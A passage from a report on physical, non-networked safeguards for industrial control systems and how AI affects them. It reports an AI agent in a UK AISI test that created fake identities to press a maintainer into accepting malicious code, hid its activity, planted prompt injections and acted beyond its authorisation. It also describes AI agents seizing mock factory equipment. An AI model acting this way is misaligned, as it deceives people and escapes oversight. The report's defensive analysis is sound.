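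The flow switch would restrict normal operation. The works could no longer treat 60 cubic metres an hour on a quiet night, as it does now, because the pump would stop. The works would have to run at full flow for part of the day and fill a storage tank. An intruder could also reduce the flow to 79 cubic metres an hour, which would stop the pump and let water leave without disinfection. The utility could have the same switch close the outlet, but then the intruder could cut off the supply. An owner who installs a physical limit therefore has to decide in advance which failure is worst.

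### Therac-25

The best-known case of removing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and it involved no attacker. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target on a turntable. That beam was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, used software mainly to make manual operation more convenient. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the Therac-25's designers put it entirely under software control and removed many of the hardware interlocks, so patients' safety depended almost completely on the program.

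Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's software contained an error that was lethal on the Therac-25. Nobody had noticed it on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits prevented overdoses. Students who entered unusual settings only blew fuses. This rare comparison is strong evidence for hardware interlocks, though it concerns a single error, and other software errors also contributed to the Therac-25 accidents.

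In 1987 the manufacturer announced fixes that included a hardware circuit to detect unsafe radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safeguard against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Such a circuit would work equally well against deliberate misuse, because it responds to an unsafe beam whatever the cause.

Designers have continued to move safety functions into software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An owner who finds a safety relay on a plant drawing therefore needs to check what operates it.

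### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, engineers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator to find out whether a cyberattack could do so. The test, called Aurora, became public that September, when CNN broadcast a video of the machine shaking and smoking.

A generator has to turn in step with the grid before a circuit breaker connects the two. A protective relay opens the breaker when it detects a fault. In the test, the relay was digital and accepted changes over a network. The engineers altered it to disconnect the generator and reconnect it out of step. Each time, the grid forced the heavy rotor back into step, and this wrecked the generator within a few minutes.

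The attackers at Natanz had also used protective equipment to attack the machines it was meant to protect. The Aurora test showed that this could work on ordinary power equipment, but a single test can't show how many other generators were vulnerable.

A non-networked control could have kept the breaker from closing at the wrong moment. A separate device wired into the breaker's closing circuit can compare the voltages on both sides and let the breaker close only when they match. An intruder who controlled the digital relay could still open the breaker and take the generator off the grid, but could not reconnect it out of sync. The device would have to react quickly enough, and if it were digital and had its own network port, an intruder might be able to attack it too.

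### Triton and the key left in "program"

Triton is malware that attackers installed in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) calls it the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life by letting a plant keep running in an unsafe condition. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

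The controllers were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, used only to shut the plant down in an emergency. The attackers moved through the office network and the plant network to the safety system, then added their own code to the controllers' built-in software. This gave them complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI. They could have stopped it from acting in an emergency, then either made the process unsafe or waited for something to go wrong.

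Each controller had a physical key switch on the front. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* quotes Schneider's Andrew Kling as saying that the key "had been left in program mode", which let the attackers change the controller's memory. Kling also said that the safety system was connected to a buffer network at the level of the customer's business systems. Schneider had an interest in stressing its customer's mistakes, but the point about the key is supported by Security Affairs, which reported that the malicious code could deliver its payload only with the switch in program mode.

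Turning the key to "run" beforehand would probably have stopped the Triton attack at its last step, even though the attackers had already crossed every network barrier. Published analyses found that once the attackers' code was in memory, it could accept commands whatever the position of the key, so an owner who turned the key after that would have been wrongly reassured.

Nobody has publicly explained why the key was in "program". Engineers are usually tempted to leave it there because they can then load changes without walking to the cabinet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the key and store it securely, and to have operators' screens show an alarm whenever the controller is in program mode. The FBI also recommended regular audits of the physical keys. These measures cost little, but they make the protection depend on staff discipline.

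The attack failed because of the attackers' errors. They used Triton in June 2017 and again in August, and bugs in it caused several controllers to detect a fault and shut the plant down safely. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the intruders. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

If Triton had worked, the plant would have had to rely on whatever protections it had outside the controllers, such as rupture discs, physical alarms and emergency procedures. Public accounts don't describe how effective these would have been.

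### Engineering for an intruder who gets in

INL has developed the idea behind these examples into a design method called cyber-informed engineering. In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Lampe and Gold (2025) explain that engineers using the method look for design choices that remove routes for an attack or reduce the damage, before anyone adds security software. They don't have to become security experts to do this, because they already know which pressures burst a pipe and which valves prevent it.

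A related INL method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, starts from the worst outcomes. It assumes that a capable attacker can get past the defences at the plant's edge, according to 1898 & Co.'s *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber Informed Engineering*. In Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* (2022), INL's Sam Chanoski describes the method as the first form of cyber-informed engineering in widespread use.

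At the example waterworks, the analysis would have four steps:

1. The team lists the outcomes that the utility cannot accept, such as poisoning customers with chlorine.
2. It traces what each outcome depends on, in this case the pump, the inlet valve, the strength of the solution and the people who can change them.
3. It works out how an attacker could bring the outcome about, for example by running the pump at full speed while cutting the flow.
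4. It changes the design so that this no longer works, or does less harm.

The need for the flow switch becomes clear only in the third step. A team that asked only how fast the pump could run would have chosen the smaller pump and not added the switch.

Lampe and Gold sort engineered controls into three types. Direct replacement swaps digital logic for a physical mechanism. The waterworks could install a dosing pump driven by the flow of water, so the chlorine dose rises and falls with the flow without any PLC. Redundancy combines a physical mechanism with the digital one, such as a simple timer that takes over the pump if the PLC fails. Boundary mechanisms, such as a relief valve or the flow switch, enforce a physical threshold.

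Simpler devices are sometimes safer. Lampe and Gold discuss variable frequency drives, which save energy by adjusting a motor's speed. Many newer drives need a software tool to configure them, which gives an intruder a way to change the settings. An engineer could instead choose a drive with small physical switches on its casing, or a plain motor starter with no speed control, at some loss of convenience or efficiency. Lampe and Gold call physical switches "not fool-proof", since anyone who can reach the drive can move them.

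Idaho National Laboratory (INL) uses "engineered controls" more broadly than this report uses "non-networked controls". INL's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* describes the lab's database of examples, which covers measures at the "physical and algorithmic levels". For example, a PLC program that compares three sensors and ignores one that disagrees with the other two counts as an engineered control. It helps against false readings, but Lampe and Gold acknowledge that an attack on the program itself can still defeat it.

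### Which safeguards to count

Safety engineers usually estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose a fault at the waterworks would push chlorine above 5 milligrams per litre once in ten years if nothing stopped it. The safety controller fails to act one time in 100, and so does the flow switch. If the failures are independent, the expected frequency is:

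1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) advise giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach digitally, even indirectly. They explain that an estimate such as one accident in 100,000 years does not account for attacks, because it is based on devices that failed by chance, whereas an attacker can disable several safeguards on purpose and at the same time.

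In the example, an intruder who can reprogram both the PLC and the safety controller makes the first two events certain. Only the flow switch remains, so each such attack has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an overdose. Without the switch, an overdose would be certain. The calculation no longer gives a frequency per year, because nobody knows how often such an attack will happen.

Even 1 in 100 may be too optimistic. The figure depends on the attack coming at a random moment, but an intruder who cannot override the flow switch over the network could still read the maintenance schedule and wait for the day when a technician has taken the switch out for cleaning. The owner therefore has reason to stop the process during such work.

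Wright and colleagues compared six common hazard analysis methods with INL's 12 principles and found that none addressed supply chain security or organisational culture. Both also matter for physical safeguards. A relief valve with the wrong spring can seem sound until it has to open, and staff who regard interlocks as a nuisance will find ways around them.

### A US law on analogue safeguards

Congress ordered a study of non-digital controls partly because of a December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, which cut power to more than 225,000 people. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) said the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology more than most American utilities do. Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) reported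 that operators restored service relatively quickly using manual backups. The bill's sponsors called their idea a "retro" approach.

In Ukraine, manual switches helped operators end the blackout but did not prevent it. That experience supports a narrower claim than the one often associated with the bill. It provides little evidence about controls such as relief valves and flow switches, which are supposed to act before damage occurs.

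Senators Angus King and Jim Risch first introduced the bill with colleagues in 2016, and it became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of the annual defence authorisation act. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required the Secretary of Energy to set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories with energy companies that volunteered. The laboratories were to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways of isolating the most critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and "physical controls". Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The law gave no agency new power to regulate, so it does not require utilities to install any of these controls.

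Most of the known results are about method. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards, model network designs for the electricity industry, and 20 categories of vulnerability in industrial control systems. None of these compares analogue safeguards with digital ones.

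The law also called for a final report on how feasible each method was. In December 2025, six years after the law passed, the department's page still listed the report as "coming soon", and no public version seems to have appeared since. The law exempts from disclosure the information that companies share under the programme, so the laboratories may have learned more than they have published. For now, the case for analogue controls rests on engineering reasoning and on incidents such as the Therac-25 accidents and the Triton attack.

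INL has continued the work with guides for substations, batteries and small local grids, along with the database of engineered controls. *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026), presented to NIST in May 2026, covers how to define engineering controls and what Lampe sees as a gap in NIST's catalogue of security measures. Official recognition of these controls could matter because security teams often work from such catalogues, and a relief valve that appears in none of them gets no credit in a security audit.

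### Shutdowns, slow damage and bypasses

A physical limit does not remove an intruder. At the example waterworks, someone who controls the PLC can lock out the operators, turn off the pump or keep the dose just below the 3 milligrams per litre at which the safety system acts. If they have also reprogrammed the safety controller, they can keep the dose at 5 milligrams per litre for weeks. The flow switch prevents none of this, and the utility still has to find the intruder and reload the program.

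Interlocks can make shutdowns easier to cause. Engineers design them to stop equipment when conditions seem unsafe, so an intruder who can make conditions seem unsafe can stop the equipment. This is usually a good tradeoff for a chemical reactor, because an idle reactor is much safer than a burst one, but stopping a water supply or an electricity grid is itself harmful. An intruder who trips the generators of many power stations at once could cause a serious blackout even though every interlock works as designed.

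Damage can also build up while a plant stays within its limits. The valve attack at Natanz seems to have been meant to wear out rotors gradually, and a limit set to prevent an immediate explosion would not necessarily prevent that. A tighter limit gives more protection, but it also stops the plant more often for harmless reasons. Each device protects only against the danger its designer had in mind, so a relief valve does nothing about a wrong mixture at normal pressure.

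These controls are also hard to apply widely. Lampe and Gold point out that engineers often design them for one specific situation. A software company can send the same patch to thousands of plants, but someone has to choose each flow switch for a particular pipe, install it and test it. A stuck switch sends no alert on its own, so the owner can add a second contact that sends the switch's position to the operator's screen. This is safe as long as no signal from the screen can move the switch.

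Staff bypass physical controls for the same reasons they bypass air gaps. If the flow at the waterworks hovers around 80 cubic metres an hour, the switch may stop the pump ten times in a shift. A technician tired of restarting it can bridge the switch's contacts with a short wire in a minute, meaning to remove it once someone has adjusted the switch. The worst-case dose is then 20 again, though the plant's drawings still show 5. An intruder could exploit the bypass over a network, even though they could not have installed it that way.

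## Channels that remain when the network is cut: people, software and AI installed on purpose

A plant with no network connection still needs repairs, software updates, new parts and advice, and people bring in all of these. At Natanz, contractors probably carried Stuxnet across the air gap. An AI outside a plant could try the same route by getting someone to carry something in. Often it wouldn't need to trick anyone, because engineers now ask AI to write control programs and procedures, then take the results into the plant themselves.

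### What people bring in

At the example waterworks, the traffic across an air gap might look like this:

| What enters | How often | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and USB drives of staff and contractors | Weekly | Dedicated scanning computer | New malicious code, or a valid program that does harm |
| Updates to PLC programs and firmware (a device's built-in software) | A few times a year | Digital signature, test on a duplicate system | Harmful code that the supplier signed, or faults that the test didn't trigger |
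| New equipment | Every few years | Inspection against a parts list | Undocumented radios, flaws in the firmware |
| Written instructions | Daily | Review by someone who knows the plant | Plausible mistakes |

A laptop or USB drive can carry anything from a new setpoint to a complete PLC program. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), removable media are a significant route for attackers because so many plants are isolated. CISA advises owners to verify signatures, restrict and audit the use of drives and, where feasible, open files in a sandbox, a closed environment where code can run without doing damage. A computer that scans files for malicious code cannot detect that a valid PLC program would add too much chlorine.

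A valid digital signature shows that an update came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the update is safe. CISA notes that attackers have compromised trusted vendors' updates. If attackers alter the software before the vendor signs it, the signature will still be valid.

Testing on a duplicate system can catch more. The utility could load the new program into a spare PLC connected to a simulated pump and watch what it does. But a test shows only how the program behaves under the conditions the testers included, and Stuxnet did nothing harmful until it found the right equipment. Many owners also can't afford a duplicate. CISA suggests that these owners ask vendors how they test their patches, but the owners then have to rely on the vendor's testing.

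New equipment can bring in hardware and software that the owner doesn't know about. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with foreign partners in January 2026, advises buyers to find out which technologies a product contains, because a hidden device could add a connection. Suppliers of older equipment rarely have a list of its software components.

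Written instructions carry very little data, but they can change things that no network message can. Suppose the flow switch at the waterworks keeps stopping the dosing pump on quiet nights. An engineer asks an AI for a solution and copies its answer into the maintenance manual, which now says to lower the switch's trip point from 80 cubic metres an hour to 20. A technician does this with a screwdriver, and the pump stops cutting out. If an intruder later reprograms the PLC, the highest possible dose is now 20 milligrams per litre instead of 5. A scanning computer would not flag the new page in the manual. A formal change process might, since CISA wants engineers, safety staff and operators to review every change to a plant before anyone makes it, but only if the staff realise that turning a screw on a switch is a change that needs review.

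### Control programs written by AI

AI assistants for PLC programming are already on the market. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) lists products from the automation companies Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R. The industrial robot maker KUKA has built such an assistant into its own engineering software. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that KUKA's assistant cut development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects, but doesn't explain how the saving was measured. Most of the researchers work for KUKA or its parent company, Midea.

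It is harder to say how many plants use AI in this way. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) surveyed firms in 19 countries on industrial AI use, but it covers only companies with annual revenues above $100 million, so it would be a poor guide to small water utilities. Cisco also has a commercial interest in industrial AI, since it sells the networks that the technology runs on.

The reported quality of the code depends heavily on what researchers measure. *Spec2Control* (2025) describes a system that turns a written account of how a plant should run into control logic. Kersting and Benndorf report that it made 98.6% of the connections correctly and cut engineering effort by at least 94%. Tu and colleagues adapted 65 tasks from the same ten plant descriptions, but they ran the resulting programs and compared their outputs with those of a hidden reference program. Their own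 system averaged 52 out of 100 across seven AI models. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two systems write different kinds of program, but a program can have almost every connection right and still do the wrong thing when it runs.

A PLC runs its program in repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, it reads the sensors, calculates and updates its outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 programming tasks, comparing the outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Code from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compiled (could be translated into a runnable program) in 97% of tasks and behaved correctly in 84%. Across all eight models, the success rate fell from 87% on tasks with the shortest reference programs to 49% on those with the longest (more than 80 lines).

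Many of the errors were brief. Chen and colleagues examined 157 faulty programs from five of the models and found that checking only the outputs at the end of each test would have missed 98 of them. An output error lasting two scans may not matter for a chlorine pump, but it could for a circuit breaker.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected AI-written programs to simulated machinery. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, but within its normal range, the lift rises without the workpiece. A test with a fast gripper would not reveal the mistake. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, in which independent jobs had to share equipment. Across all its programs that passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% of cases ended in failure or broke a safety rule.

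These rates come from single attempts without tools, and stronger models have since been released, so an engineer using a current assistant would probably see fewer errors. It is less clear how much it helps to let a model test and revise its code. Kim and colleagues tried four methods of this kind and found no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues had each model write five versions, along with tests to choose between them, and the average success rate rose from 75% to 83%. In Tu and colleagues' experiments with one model, adding a review of the requirements, a compiler and live tests raised the score from 23 to 54.

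Even with all those checks, 24% of the outputs that Tu and colleagues examined had a wrong value. About 70% of these errors occurred when a sensor reading was beyond its limit. Errors matter more in those conditions because operators rarely see such readings and need the program most when they occur.

When an AI writes both a program and its tests, it can make the same mistake in both. Kim and colleagues describe a machine that had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The AI-written program waited for the receiver's sensor to confirm the handover before letting go, but the sensor could confirm it only after the release, so the machine waited forever. The AI's tests contained the same mistake, so the program passed. Tests written by an engineer who knows the machine, or a trial on the machine itself, would be much more likely to expose such an error.

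All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes. A program written to cause harm could pass every test and act only under a condition the tests left out. Falling error rates may make such a program harder to catch, because an engineer who reads closely when one program in four has a fault may stop reading when the rate falls to one in 500.

Running the model inside the company does not remove this risk. Tu and colleagues describe using self-hosted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that confidential plant designs never leave the building. Self-hosting stops an outsider from sending the model instructions over the internet, but the programs the model writes still go into the PLCs, and its behaviour still depends on training done elsewhere.

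### The attempt to pressure a maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model tried to get malicious code into real software by deceiving the person responsible for that software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the model at the time. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

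In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent was looking for a way to complete its task, and its instructions had not mentioned deception.

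AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also behaved this way in some correctly configured runs. AISI's early analysis found mixed evidence on how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

An agent trying to reach an isolated plant could attempt something similar. Suppliers build open-source components into their products, so a supplier could unknowingly include malicious code from such a project in an update and sign it, and a contractor could then carry the update to the plant on a laptop. Someone could notice at each step, but the activity at AISI went on from 25 to 28 July before its security team spotted unusual traffic. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure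 and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One maintainer's refusal is also weak evidence of how often such pressure would work, and the operators of a small waterworks have much less practice at judging code.

The agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. At a plant whose engineers use AI assistants, a supplier's manual could contain a sentence that no engineer notices but that changes what the assistant writes after reading the file. The scanning computer would pass the file as harmless. CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in OT lists this type of attack, known as prompt injection, among the risks that owners should plan for.

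### Official advice on AI that owners install

Owners who want AI to help run a plant can consult three recent official documents: CISA's guidance from December 2025, the NCSC's principles from January 2026 and CISA's zero-trust guidance from April 2026. Zero trust means checking every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already on the network. All three documents are voluntary, and the NCSC calls its principles goals rather than minimum requirements.

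They agree that data should mostly flow out of the plant, but they differ on what that means. In December CISA and its partners recommended pushing data out to the AI, with one-way transfer where the data has to cross into business networks. The April guidance describes OT networks as mainly sending data out, with few connections coming in. The NCSC says that every connection should start from inside the plant, so that outsiders find nothing open to connect to. This helps against the scanning and break-ins behind many recent attacks, but a connection that starts inside can still bring back a reply. If the waterworks asked an AI service for a setpoint every hour, it would follow the NCSC's rule and still receive 24 commands a day. A data diode pointing outwards would block those replies.

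The December guidance treats human approval differently for AI that recommends and AI that acts. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. CISA urges more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It suggests limits or separate sensor readings that bring in a person at predetermined points. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", which would rule out letting a chatbot decide whether to silence the high-chlorine alarm at the example waterworks.

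In the April guidance, CISA also recommends a second proof of identity before anyone changes the controller logic of a critical system, and notes that plants often use physical presence for this. If an engineer has to stand at the cabinet and turn a key, an AI assistant in the office can't load a program on its own, but the engineer can still load a bad program that the assistant wrote.

An owner also has to be able to run the plant without the AI. CISA's December guidance calls for plants to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with the thresholds for doing so set in advance. Contracts should let the owner switch off AI features in purchased equipment. The NCSC asks whether operations could continue by hand if a connection failed, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Staff may be the weak point, since CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills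 they would need when it fails.

### An adviser outside the diode

Suppose the example waterworks follows this advice. A data diode sends the plant's readings to the office, where an AI model analyzes them and recommends a chlorine setpoint. No network message can return to the plant, so the recommendation appears on an office screen and someone phones it to the operator, who types it into the plant's control screen.

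Kersting and Benndorf would place this at the safest of their four levels of AI access, which run from advice through writing and compiling code to loading it into the PLC. They say that advice carries no risk of unintended changes to hardware. A model at that level can't make such changes itself, because it has no tool that reaches the PLC, but its advice may still lead to them. When a person changes the setpoint on the model's recommendation and the new readings reach the model through the diode, the model and the plant form a control loop, with the person in place of a return cable.

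Whether the person adds any protection depends partly on time. If the model makes one recommendation a day, the operator can measure the chlorine with a handheld kit, look at the weather and the recent readings, and call a colleague if the number seems odd. Now suppose the utility wants tighter control and the model sends a new setpoint every eight minutes, or 60 in an eight-hour shift. If a handheld test takes five minutes, testing before every change would take:

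60 × 5 = 300 minutes, or five hours

The operator has other work to do and will soon type the numbers in as they arrive. The utility has then rebuilt the command path that the diode was supposed to remove.

The operator also needs evidence that the model can't influence. The diode helps, because nothing in the office can alter the readings on the plant's own screen. An operator who relies instead on a chart the model drew is checking the model against its own output. An emailed second opinion can be just as weak, since one agent in the AISI test posed as several people. An email from "the chlorine supplier" that supports the recommendation should count for little unless the operator confirms it by calling the supplier on a known number.

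Even good evidence may answer the wrong question. Suppose the model lowers the setpoint from 1.0 by 0.02 milligrams per litre each day. Every step looks trivial, and the handheld kit confirms each time that the water contains exactly what the setpoint asks for. After 25 days the dose has halved:

1.0 − 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 milligrams per litre

The safety system doesn't respond, because it acts only on high chlorine. The operator would catch the drift by comparing each recommendation with a fixed range that the utility's engineers had approved, such as 0.9 to 1.2, instead of with yesterday's value. Anything outside the range would need a second person and a written reason. The fixed range also makes CISA's advice about change approval workable, because a committee can't meet about every setpoint but can meet once about the range.

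Controls inside the plant limit the harm bad advice can do. The PLC accepts only setpoints between 0.5 and 2, and the safety system stops the pump at 3, so even an operator who enters every setpoint the adviser suggests can't poison anyone this way. The arrangement becomes much more dangerous if operators take the adviser's advice on anything else. After a year of good setpoints, they may also trust it when it suggests a new PLC program, a different trip point for the flow switch, or turning the controller's key to "program" before an update. Each of these changes would remove a limit that had made the adviser's earlier mistakes harmless, so the utility would be wise to accept only setpoints from it and send everything else through a full review.

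The utility can test whether its operators check the model's recommendations by occasionally inserting a wrong one, outside the approved range but within what the PLC accepts, with a supervisor ready to intervene. An operator who has accepted 1,000 recommendations in a row may have received excellent ones or may have stopped checking, and the utility can't tell which from the record alone. If operators catch 18 out of 20 wrong recommendations, they are a real but imperfect check. If they catch only two, the utility should treat the model as directly connected to the pump.

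## What AI agents have done in tests and attacks on industrial systems

AI agents have taken control of industrial equipment in laboratories, and in at least one real intrusion an AI tried to log in to the gateway of a water utility's control system. In each case the AI either started on a network that led to the equipment or worked on equipment that researchers had given it. No published test or incident shows an AI crossing an air gap or a data diode, but this is weak evidence that these barriers stop AI agents unless it is known how many agents have faced one.

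### The UK institute's industrial range

The fullest series of results comes from AISI, which built two cyber ranges, or practice networks that an AI can attack without harming anyone. One represents a company's office network and requires 32 steps to take over. The other, called Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and requires seven. The AI starts with a foothold inside each network, so neither range tests whether it could break in from the internet.

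*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the industrial range, the most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three. Progress was faster on the office range. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which requires more money but no more skill from an attacker, improved results by up to 59%.

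Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the office range, in three of ten attempts, but it failed the industrial range. AISI cautioned that this failure didn't show the model was weak at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the range's IT sections. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished the industrial range in three of ten attempts and the office range in six.

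Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate. Three successes would be unsurprising for a model whose true rate was anywhere between about 10% and 60%. An attacker who can try again may not need a high rate anyway. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would have triggered alerts. At a real plant, a failed attempt may set off an alarm that allows defenders to stop the next one. The results therefore apply best to small, poorly monitored networks, such as those at many water utilities.

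An attack of this kind works only if every step works. Suppose the seven steps were independent and equally hard. A 30% chance of finishing would then mean a chance of about 84% at each step:

0.84⁷ ≈ 0.30

If the model improved to 95% per step, it would finish about 70% of the time:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

The real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a model can go from failing to often succeeding within a few months. It also shows why a barrier that no message can pass differs from one that is difficult to pass. If one of the seven steps requires sending a command inwards through a diode that only lets data out, the chance of finishing by that route is zero, however good the model becomes at the other six. A model finished the industrial range, so the range can't have contained such a step.

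These results date from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have since come out. AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly. The tasks cover general hacking skills, not industrial equipment. But the April version of Mythos Preview had got stuck on office technology, so better general skills may well have been what the newer version needed.

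### How dependable an office network is as a buffer

In plants that follow the Purdue model, an intruder from the internet usually has to get through the office network before reaching the control systems. Booz Allen, an American consultancy and defence contractor, tested 18 American and Chinese AI models against a live office network with intrusion detection for *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026). Each model worked without human help or special software around it.

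All but one of the models got into the network, and four gained administrator control of it. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so from outside without a stolen login. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government, and its report calls for more work on AI attack and defence, so the company gains from an alarming result. However, it scored the models from the network's own logs and ignored the models' accounts of their success.

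Some of the findings give plant owners reason to doubt that AI developers will keep this ability out of attackers' hands. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to software that gave it tools and memory and helped it recover from errors. OpenAI's general model refused a request to attack stealthily, but a version tuned for cybersecurity work carried out the same request. GLM-5.2, one of the four models that gained administrator control, is Chinese, so American companies can't withhold the ability by themselves.

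This evidence suggests that an owner should treat the office network as hostile when deciding what to put between it and the plant, though it doesn't show a model reaching a controller.

### Sixteen minutes in a model factory

Booz Allen's next tests, made public in October, used industrial equipment. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that the company had built a mock manufacturing plant in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. It contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory.

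The testers gave the models the plant's network address ranges but no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The rules required the models to stop for human approval before anything physical happened, so the tests don't show what the models would have done unsupervised.

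Pogorelec reports that one model took just over 16 minutes to start acting in the control zone once it was past the outer defences. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, gives the same figure and counts it from the moment the perimeter was compromised, so it excludes the time an attacker would need to get that far. The figure is also from a single run, not an average. Meeting all eight objectives isn't a success rate, because a model could fail several times before it met an objective.

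Even if 16 minutes is a best case, it is a problem for owners who plan to disconnect in an emergency. The intruders in Poland took about an hour and a half from their first activity in the heat and power plant to the attack on its controllers. At the example waterworks, the supervisor lives 40 minutes away. If an alarm had sounded as soon as a model breached the perimeter and the supervisor had left at once, the model would have reached the control network after 16 minutes and been there for another 24 before anyone arrived to pull the cable.

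The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' built-in functions. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but Pogorelec notes that this used to take several specialists days of work. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way.

Local equipment also blocked the models' actions at times. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The model could not have changed that setting over the network if it was a physical switch on the drive, but it might have done so on a later attempt if the setting was a stored value.

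A live connection lets an attacker notice and correct mistakes during an attack. In one test, a model changed the wrong version of the operators' display, saw that nothing happened, found the right version and eventually took over the control room's screens. The makers of Stuxnet couldn't count on correcting a mistake like that, whereas Booz Allen's models learned about the plant while attacking it.

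The same model found one gateway server with open, logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It recognised that it could command the controllers from there and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Owners install such gateways because one connection is easier to manage than 14, but an intruder who gets onto the server can reach all the devices without needing their 14 separate passwords.

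Another model identified a protective relay as critical to safety and devised a method that might have let it take control of the relay under the right conditions. Relays of this general type wrecked the generator in the Aurora test. The model did not carry out the attack, so this case is weaker evidence than the robotic arm case.

Both accounts call the laboratory isolated, but it was isolated only from the outside world. The models were inside the laboratory, so the isolation did not block their access to the controllers.

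### Adapting an attack to another controller

An attacker who can't get into a controller with a default password may need an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a device. An exploit written for one model of PLC usually fails on another, even from the same maker, and few people have the skill to adapt it. This has given owners of unusual equipment some protection.

In September 2026 the security company Forescout described an experiment in which its researchers used AI to adapt an exploit for one PLC to work on another. The adapted exploit let them run code of their choosing on the second controller, which gives an attacker much more than the ability to crash it.

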